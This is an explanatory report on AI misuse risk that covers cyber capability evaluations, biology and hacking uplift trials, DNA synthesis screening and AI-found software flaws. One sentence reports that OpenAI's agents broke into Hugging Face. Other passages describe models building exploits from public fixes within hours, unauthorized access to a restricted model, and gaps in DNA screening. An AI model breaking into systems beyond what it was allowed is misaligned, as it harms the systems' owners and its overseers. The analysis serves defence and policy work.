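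Google DeepMind's proposed method for evaluating AI's cyberattack capabilities focuses on the effort an attack takes. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a steep fall in the effort needed for stages that used to take a lot of time or expertise. They divide an attack into seven stages: researching the target, preparing the tools, delivering them, exploiting a weakness, installing lasting access, controlling the compromised machines, and carrying out the final aim, such as copying files.

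The researchers started with over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. To find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most, they used records of past breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical cases. They then chose tests to show whether a model could make those stages cheaper. They compare the method to measuring inflation, because defenders could track the price of a typical set of attacks the way statisticians track the price of a typical basket of goods.

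The same reasoning applies to AI test results. A high score on a stage that attackers already find easy changes little, while a modest gain at a bottleneck can make a whole class of attacks affordable. The framework paper acknowledges that estimates of these costs are subjective and depend on the context. Its tests recorded whether a model could solve a challenge alone, which only indirectly measures how much money or time the model would save a human attacker.

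In those tests, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including 40% of those about avoiding detection and attribution but only 6.25% of those about exploiting weaknesses. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mostly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. These findings are now out of date, given how well Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro did on Moonshot's own test of these skills. Scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable, but defenders can no longer assume that AI doesn't make it easier to exploit weaknesses, and they have to repeat the analysis as models improve.

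### Is laboratory skill a lasting bottleneck?

In biology, many experts have hoped that hands-on work would remain an obstacle because it requires tacit knowledge. This is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to keep a sample sterile or recognise healthy cells. If text from a chatbot can't replace it, someone with no training will struggle to make a biological weapon, whatever information the model provides.

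AI helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as well as they could have.

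The largest published test of hands-on work is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks related to making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The models ran without their safety filters. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

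The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with the internet but no AI (6.6%) succeeded, a difference far too small to be meaningful. On the separate tasks, the largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, but this gap also fell just short of statistical significance.

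Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore reduce the success rate by about a quarter or more than double it. A gain of 1.4 times could still be important if it applied at every step, since three independent gains of that size would multiply to about 2.7. For the core sequence, however, the estimated gain was only 1.32 times, again with a wide interval.

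The AI group did get further through the tasks. More of its members reached each of 21 stages, out of the 22 the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days earlier. AI seems to have helped people start and continue the tasks, even when it didn't help them finish.

These results surprised specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 27% success with AI and 12% without. Forecasters overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much AI would help them.

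The data also allow a rough check of the independence assumption. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task. Without AI, they were 55% for growing cells, 18% for assembling DNA and 12% for producing the virus, which multiply to 1.2%. With AI, they were 69%, 16% and 18%, which multiply to 2.0%. The share of participants who actually completed all three tasks was 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. Allowing for this raises the predictions to 2.2% and 2.9%, still well below the actual rates. Only nine people completed all three tasks, so chance could explain some of the remaining gap, but the pattern fits the idea that a few capable people succeed at step after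 step.

### What the laboratory trial leaves open

The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. The result is good evidence against a very large effect of these models on these novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

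The trial also left out some steps of a real attack and simplified others. Participants didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of this, and suppliers and authorities could intervene in much of it. But a real attacker might also have more than 156 hours, friends with relevant training, or better tools than a chat window.

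A later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenges the idea that poor laboratory skills explain the low success rate. It re-examined the DNA task using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the practical work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 made a last attempt using an approach that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%.

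If all 56 had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 23 people would have completed the task, almost twice as many as actually did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right approach may also have been better at the practical work. It still shows that bad advice from the models, which AI developers can fix, was at least part of the bottleneck. The SecureBio and RAND researchers who did the analysis report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

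Even without better advice, the practical barrier may be weaker than people hope. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without AI or a teacher, which supports their argument for that skill, but the low success rates for the other two core tasks count against it. Trained researchers use AI heavily but seem to get less help from it in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

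People with some training could be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that someone with basic university biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. The laboratory trial doesn't support this. Half of its participants came from biological fields, and prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped them grow cells, the only task with enough successes to check. But the trial excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it didn't test those with practical training. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence on hands-on work is more than a year behind the technology.

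Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a newer trial on cyberattacks, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges, half of them with AI. Most estimates of how much AI helped people complete whole attacks were statistically insignificant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the first questions, perhaps because AI gave them the basic skills and the motivation to continue.

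That resembles the laboratory trial, in which AI users were also more likely to begin tasks. In both cases, AI may do more to raise N, the number of people who make a serious attempt, than p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If so, defenders could see many more failed attacks well before they see many more successful ones. But the cyber trial may understate what open-weight models allow, because half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times. Someone using an open-weight model without safeguards would lose less time to refusals.

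A single round of trials like these can't settle the matter for good, because the models keep changing. One of the laboratory trial's organisers has proposed running such trials about every six months, in a piece published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, but he thinks later ones could be faster. If a trial found a large effect, the developer of a closed model could tighten its safeguards, but he notes that this doesn't work for releases that can't be rolled back. For an open-weight model, the results can only help defenders see which steps have become easier and where they need to build new barriers.

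## How can harmful uses be made harder to attempt?

Attackers who have a capable AI model still have to decide whether an attempt is worth the trouble. Ronald Clarke, a British criminologist, developed a way of influencing that decision in the 1970s and 1980s. His method, situational crime prevention, changes the circumstances in which offenders commit one particular kind of crime, rather than trying to reform the offenders. This suits AI misuse because nobody can identify in advance the few users who mean harm.

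Clarke and his colleague Derek Cornish eventually listed 25 techniques. Many increase the effort a crime takes or the risk of getting caught, or reduce the reward. A steering lock makes a car harder to steal, a hidden transmitter helps police find it, and a phone that its owner can disable remotely is worth less to a thief. Bans on tools that make intimate images also increase the effort, at least for casual users. The other techniques, such as removing excuses, matter more for impulsive offences than for planned attacks.

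Splitting the attacker's cost in the condition for a profitable attack, p × G > c, shows where each kind of technique acts:

p × G > e + q × F

Here e is the cost of the effort, q the chance of punishment and F the size of the penalty. In the invented attack on a small firm, the expected gain is $500 and the cost with AI is $200. Suppose the attacker would pay $20,000 to avoid the penalty. A 1% chance of punishment adds $200, for a total cost of $400, so the attack is still profitable, but a 2% chance brings the total to $600, which is more than the expected gain.

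Raising e, or lowering p or G, is deterrence by denial. Raising q or F is deterrence by punishment.

### The chance of being caught

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of the research, Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of the sentence. Doubling the penalty therefore works less well in practice than doubling the chance of punishment, though in theory the two are equally effective.

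Two natural experiments suggest that a higher chance of being caught deters crime more than a harsher sentence does. In Florida, young people face much harsher sentences once they turn 18 and adult courts take over. David Lee and Justin McCrary found that the odds of offending fell by only about 2% at that age. In Buenos Aires, the government posted police outside Jewish institutions after a bombing in 1994. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found about 75% fewer car thefts on the guarded blocks than on unguarded ones. The guards raised a thief's chance of being caught but didn't change the sentence for car theft. Both studies concern ordinary crime, and a terrorist who expects to die in the attack may not care about either factor.

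Anonymity lowers an attacker's chance of being punished. If that chance falls from 2% to 0.02%, the penalty would have to be a hundred times larger to deter the attacker equally. Pan and Cheng (2025) point out in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that open-weight models make misuse harder to detect.

Attackers are also hard to identify after a biological attack. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect, who died before prosecutors charged him. Methods have improved since, but the country is still not fully ready to identify who is behind the next attack, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* of work by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense.

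Longer prison sentences will do little to deter AI misuse while offenders expect to stay anonymous. A more promising approach is to look for a step where they have to identify themselves. Someone can run a model in private but has to give a delivery address and a means of payment to order a physical product.

### Why DNA synthesis is a choke point

A choke point is a step or supply that many harmful plans need and that few organisations control. Synthetic DNA is the example that biosecurity specialists have worked on longest. A researcher submits a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Laboratories use this service every day for work on vaccines, cancer treatments and crops, but it could also supply someone who wants to build a dangerous virus without access to a natural sample.

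*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes a comparison of more than 200 points at which someone could intervene against biological attacks, in which synthetic DNA looked the most promising. One reason is that almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires it, whereas restricting a special breed of laboratory mouse would only affect work on the few pathogens that need it. An order for DNA also reveals something about the buyer's purpose, since few people have a reason to buy part of the smallpox genome, while labs of all kinds buy pipettes. Longer, gene-length pieces are also hard to make well, so only about 200 companies worldwide sell them.

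The price of DNA is no longer a barrier to misuse. According to IFP, the genetic material for a poliovirus cost scientists $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today.

### How a provider screens an order

Screening involves a check on the sequence, a check on the customer and, where either raises a concern, a decision by a person.

For the first check, software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Free tools can compare thousands of letters of DNA per second, so IFP thinks providers can no longer claim this check costs too much. A match doesn't mean the customer is dangerous, since vaccine researchers often order parts of viruses.

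In the customer check, staff assess whether the buyer is who they claim to be and has a plausible use for the material. They look at the buyer's institution and publications, and at whether the buyer appears on sanctions lists. This used to be the expensive part, but IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer.

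Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software flags a sequence, the provider investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. This is harder because malicious orders are rare. In a hypothetical case where software flags 1% of a million orders and only one order is malicious, staff have to examine 10,000 orders to find it. A provider that tires of delaying honest customers will be tempted to approve flagged orders without investigating them.

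### Redesigned proteins

Comparing an order with known threats works less well when a dangerous sequence doesn't resemble them. AI design tools can change much of a protein's sequence while preserving its function, according to computer predictions.

*Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, tested whether screening tools could detect AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. The tools could not do so reliably until a software update, after which they detected on average about 97% of the versions judged most likely to still work. The team did not make the proteins, so the share that would have been harmful is unknown.

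Updating screening software is a good example of adaptation because screening companies can do it without the cooperation of any AI developer. But the software now has to keep up with the design tools. Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that supports DNA security, warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many current screening procedures may need further repairs because of what AI agents can do.

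### Who screens, and who doesn't

DNA synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily, after a reporter from *The Guardian* embarrassed them in 2006 by having a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. Three years later, five large providers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). The consortium now has members in the United States, Europe, the UK and China.

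The voluntary system still has large gaps. In 2025 the IFP report team had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions. A study that year suggested many providers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Other researchers disputed its methods, but IFP reports that several unpublished tests, run with industry and governments, support the general finding.

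*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, cites expert estimates that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. This figure isn't directly comparable to IFP's goal that more than 80% of companies should screen by 2030, because it counts orders rather than companies. Large companies handle most orders, so most orders can be screened even if many small companies don't screen. An attacker can choose one of those small companies, so the share of companies that screen is a better guide to the risk.

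Companies that don't screen have understandable reasons. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the danger seems remote. Screening costs money and sometimes means turning down a sale, while everyone shares the benefit. Gammack complains that a provider that skips the checks may win the order. This is why some manufacturers have asked to be regulated. In June 2026 they joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in signing an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

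### The law in late 2026

No American law requires every provider to screen, but a 2024 federal framework told scientists with government funding for the life sciences to buy only from providers that did. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, sets out the new rules. Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

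- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New ones must not run any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

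These penalties should make honest institutions more careful about where they buy. They do much less to stop an attacker with private money, who can still buy from a supplier that serves only private customers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*, cites Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who also objects that the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves shorter pieces unchecked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy doesn't cover the many machines already in laboratories. It only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. NIST, which has to write the standards and test the screening software, has no guaranteed funding for this work.

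Congress could close the largest gap. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the Senate in January, would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules on DNA synthesis. NTI wants any version that combines this bill with a similar House bill to cover every supplier, whoever the customer is. Neither bill had passed by mid-November, and both will have to be reintroduced if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

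The UK government published voluntary screening guidance for providers in October 2024. According to IFP, the government made mandatory screening a priority in 2025. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that includes screening duties, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve it before it becomes law. New Zealand has also introduced legislation. IFP wrote that, as of June 2026, no government had put a mandate into effect.

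National rules can affect companies abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) predicts that foreign companies will adopt screening if they need it to sell in the United States. IFP describes a German provider that bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

### How much does partial coverage help?

Gammack thinks one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* likewise warns that a single poorly regulated supplier can defeat the system. IFP rejects this weakest-link view and expects risk to fall meaningfully once about 70–80% of providers screen.

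A simple calculation helps explain the disagreement. Suppose that a provider that screens catches 90% of dangerous orders, that one successful order is enough, and that the attacker chooses providers at random. These are illustrative figures:

| Share of providers that screen | Chance that a single order gets through | Chance that at least one of three orders gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 99% |
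| 50% | 55% | 91% |
| 80% | 28% | 63% |
| 100% | 10% | 27% |

If providers only refuse suspicious orders, the attacker can try again, so the last column applies and raising coverage from 20% to 50% achieves very little. Partial coverage is much more useful if the first refusal leads to a report and an arrest, because the attacker then gets only one attempt. Reporting and record-keeping may therefore add as much protection as refusal does, and they also raise q, the chance of punishment.

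The calculation assumes that attackers don't know which providers screen. An attacker who knows will go straight to a provider that doesn't screen, and the weakest-link view is then correct. IFP compares the ideal system to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police recover stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one.

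It is harder to hide which DNA providers screen orders than which cars are protected against theft. IFP advises against publishing a list of companies that screen, because it would reveal the ones that don't. The new American policy creates a similar problem, since scientists have to know which suppliers are certified. A law that covered every supplier would remove this problem within the United States.

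IFP's threshold of 70–80% comes from its own model, and nobody has data on real attackers to check it against. Reaching it would depend heavily on China, which has 33% of gene-length providers according to IFP, compared with 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Mandates in the United States and the EU would cover 36% of companies, well short of the 50–60% at which the benefits in IFP's model begin to grow quickly. Adding China would bring the total to 69%, so reaching the threshold would also require some companies elsewhere to screen voluntarily.

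### Does closing an opportunity only move the harm?

The standard objection to situational prevention is displacement, in which offenders switch to another method, target, supplier or place. In the best-known review of the evidence, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) examined 102 evaluations of prevention projects, which contained 574 observations where they could look for displacement. They found it in 26% of the observations. In 27% the benefits spread instead, and crime also fell in places or categories that the project hadn't covered, perhaps because offenders didn't know exactly where the measure stopped.

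The 26% is the share of observations that showed any displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. To measure the net effect, Guerette and Bowers used 13 studies with enough data on neighbouring areas. When crime moved to those areas, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so complete displacement seems to be uncommon.

Most of these projects dealt with crimes such as burglary and car theft, which often depend on a convenient opportunity. Determined groups may adapt more. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Evidence from burglary therefore applies fairly well to opportunistic fraudsters but poorly to terrorists with a long-term plan.

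Displacement also depends on whether a safeguard covers existing products or only new ones. In the early 1960s West Germany required steering locks on all cars, old and new, and car theft fell. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971. Thefts of new cars dropped, but thieves turned to older ones. Like the British rule, the American rule on benchtop synthesizers applies only to new machines and leaves old ones in use.

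If the developer of a closed model strengthens its safeguards, people misusing it may switch to open-weight models, as Goemans and colleagues expect. DNA screening avoids this problem because it applies no matter which model gave the advice.

### The methamphetamine crackdown

Cutting off a supply can have a large effect, but that effect can fade quickly. In May 1995 the US government shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the starting chemicals for the country's illegal methamphetamine. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009) measured the results in *The War on Drugs*, using mostly Californian data.

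| Measure | Change after the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Price | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Hospital admissions related to amphetamines | Fell by 50% |
| Admissions to drug treatment | Fell by 35% |
| Use among people under arrest | Fell by 55% |

The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests came close to their earlier levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even at the height of the shortage.

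The quick recovery suggests that producers, who had customers waiting and a large profit to make, found other supplies. A person who wants to make a biological weapon has no such market and no experienced network of suppliers, which might make a barrier last longer. But drug producers needed a steady flow of chemicals, whereas a biological attacker might need to get past the barrier only once. A measure that halves supply can therefore work against a drug but still fail to prevent a pandemic.

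Even a temporary effect can be worthwhile. The shutdown prevented many hospital admissions before its effect wore off. IFP similarly describes DNA screening as a way to gain time until vaccines, protective equipment and other defences are ready.

### Tests for a good choke point

A good choke point has few suppliers, because regulators can then inspect all of them and easily notice newcomers. Two companies supplied most of the methamphetamine precursors, which made a sudden shutdown possible. About 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, which is few enough to regulate but too many to rely on voluntary compliance. Having few suppliers isn't enough, however, because the methamphetamine market recovered even though its precursor suppliers were more concentrated than DNA suppliers are.

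For controls on an item to work, most harmful plans must also require that item. Gronvall warns that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and a person with a natural sample of a pathogen may not need to order its genome. Monrad and colleagues are therefore starting work on controls for live pathogens, contract research companies and automated laboratories. If DNA screening stops 70% of plans and a second, independent control stops half of the rest, 15% get through both.

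The burden on legitimate users should be low. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would avoid £3.50 in pandemic harm for every £1 spent. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. The cost of screening is more certain and looks small, at around a dollar per customer for AI-assisted checks. Delays for honest scientists are harder to express in money, and they would grow if regulators responded to each new threat by flagging more orders.

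The last test is whether attackers have an easy substitute. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use it to compare nuclear weapons with AI. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is very hard to replace. AI has no equivalent because the techniques for building it are well known. They therefore think a policy that depends on controlling AI models is brittle, and they recommend several defences at later stages, including screening synthetic biology orders.

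Synthetic DNA is harder to control than uranium but easier to control than AI models, and it may be getting harder. Benchtop machines let laboratories make DNA themselves, and Monrad and colleagues report that new ways of assembling genomes from short pieces mean that screening gene-length sequences is not enough by itself. They want to extend screening to shorter sequences and to secure the machines, but they know of nobody working full-time on securing them. Although they have advocated screening for years, they are willing to give it lower priority if these ways around it spread faster than the controls.

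## Can defenders keep ahead of AI-assisted attacks on software?

Attacks on software have no choke point like DNA synthesis, because attackers do not need to order materials from a supplier. But many attacks need a flaw in the target's software, and defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers use them. Both sides can use the same AI models to search for flaws. The offence-defence balance describes which side a capability helps more, given what each side spends.

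### Why more searching can help attackers first and defenders later

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that the balance between attackers and defenders can change as both sides invest more. In their models of cyberattacks and ground invasions, extra investment by both sides favours attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high.

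A simplified calculation shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has n flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability f, independently of each other. Defenders write a fix for every flaw they find, and a typical system has installed a share s of those fixes. The number of flaws that attackers can use is then

n × f × (1 − s × f)

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

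| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if systems install every fix | If they install 80% | If they install 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 | 60 |

If systems install every fix, the number of usable flaws rises to 25 and then falls almost to zero as attackers and defenders search more, the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. If systems install only 80% of fixes, about 20 flaws stay open even when defenders find nearly everything. If they install fewer than half, more searching by both sides always helps the attackers.

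Two of the assumptions are doubtful. Attackers and defenders who use the same models will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders as long as they search first. Developers also keep adding code, so n can grow while everyone searches.

The formula leaves out some advantages on each side. Companies can search private code that attackers can't see, and test it before release. A single fix can protect every user. But an attacker needs only one usable flaw and can look for it in any program the target runs.

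Kapoor and Narayanan expect defenders to benefit from AI, and they cite earlier software that finds flaws automatically as a precedent. One such technique, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones make it crash. Attackers can use fuzzing too, but developers can run it before they release their code, and it became mainly a defensive tool. However, a fuzzer only shows that something is wrong, and a skilled person then has to turn the crash into an attack. Current AI models can do some of that work as well, so the precedent only partly applies.

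### Where defenders lose time

Closing a software flaw usually takes five steps. Someone finds it and reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write a fix and release it, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, went through all five in 2026. Either could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Together they were nicknamed PHP2Shell and became the year's best-known example of AI-assisted discovery.

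Finding the flaws took the longest. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, writes that people had raised the possibility of such attacks as early as 2004, but nobody could make one work. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but it may also create more work for maintainers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that AI-written reports used to be mostly wrong, and that they took little effort to produce but a long time to check. Within a few months the models improved, and Mozilla built better ways to filter their output.

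Private reporting gives maintainers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. On 11 August, the security firm Calif told the PHP team about a way to exploit the language, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*. OpenAI independently traced the problem to the same cause. Researchers at Wiz, Google's security company, started looking on 19 August and reported their findings five days later. If several groups can find the same old flaw within weeks, maintainers can't count on attackers taking much longer.

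The fix came out 71 days after Calif's report. PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years but hadn't thought it urgent, and they had debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The team has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant for a security team only in May.

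Releasing a fix starts a race between attackers and defenders, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports that in June, Anthropic measured how fast its own models could do this with 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Its strongest model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, turned eight of the fixes into working exploits, or programs that take advantage of a flaw, in about twelve hours. It built the first within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the Firefox version that contained the fix. In 2020, the security firm Mandiant found that 16 of 25 flaws took a month or longer to exploit.

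Keeping source code private didn't help much. Mythos Preview worked out 18 of 21 flaws in the core of Windows in under six hours, for about $2,200, without seeing Microsoft's original code. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in showing what they can do, but these tests used real fixes with known answers.

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming available and its installation on the systems that need it. It is short for Firefox, which updates itself, but can be very long for PHP. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations online ran versions the project no longer supported. Many other installations are inside firewalls, routers and industrial machines, where the owner can't simply install a new copy. *Hai aggiornato PHP?* (IlSoftware.it, 2026) explains that the manufacturer has to adapt the fix, test it and issue new firmware, and that a factory may then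 have to schedule a shutdown to install it.

Even careful administrators make mistakes. Alpine Linux, an open-source project, first upgraded the GitLab server that stores its code to the version just before the repaired one. It then installed a later version, but the fix was missing from Alpine's particular setup, according to the security company Hacktron. Alpine found no evidence of a successful attack but couldn't rule one out, so it rebuilt the server and reset every password.

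### Project Glasswing and the head start

Defenders had some warning in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model publicly, because people could use it to find unknown flaws and write exploits for them. Instead, it gave selected technology, security and financial organisations early access through Project Glasswing (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, 2026). Participants were to use the model to find and fix flaws in software that many other systems depend on.

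Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, despite the restriction. They could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

The clearest figures on what the programme achieved come from Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released two weeks after the announcement, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. An earlier search with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Buntz (2026), in *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity*, reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in April 2026, compared with 31 in April 2025.

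Buntz reports that only three of the 271 warranted their own entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, and describes the rest as less severe problems, extra hardening and repairs to long-dormant code. But attackers often combine several flaws, and some in the sample Mozilla published could help an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. One serious flaw was 20 years old.

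Mozilla reached a hopeful conclusion similar to Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory. When only people could find the subtlest flaws, an attacker could spend months looking for one, while the defender had to find them all. If machines can find every flaw that people can, the search takes little effort for anyone and the attacker loses that advantage. Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that human experts could discover but Mythos Preview could not. However, a single search can still miss individual flaws of a kind it is able to find.

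OpenAI runs a similar programme, Patch the Planet, which gives researchers its most advanced models to look for flaws in widely used software. Calif worked on PHP as part of the programme, though people still did much of the thinking. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the security consultant Daniel Card explains that a human started from a similar flaw found in 2004 and chose where the model should look.

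Programmes for selected partners leave out most people who run or maintain software. These people may need open models, as Hugging Face did after OpenAI's agents broke in.

### GLM-5.3 and the patch gap

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build exploits, it came third among the models Z.ai compared.

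Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, which is useful for defence. The model also got better at exploiting them, although Z.ai hadn't aimed for that. Its ExploitBench score was more than double GLM-5.2's, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A developer may therefore be unable to train a good defensive tool without also producing an offensive one.

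Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of its staged release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) repeats a remark he made a few weeks earlier, that the weights had been public for over a month. The weights therefore came out about five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, within the four to seven months that AISI had estimated for cyber capabilities.

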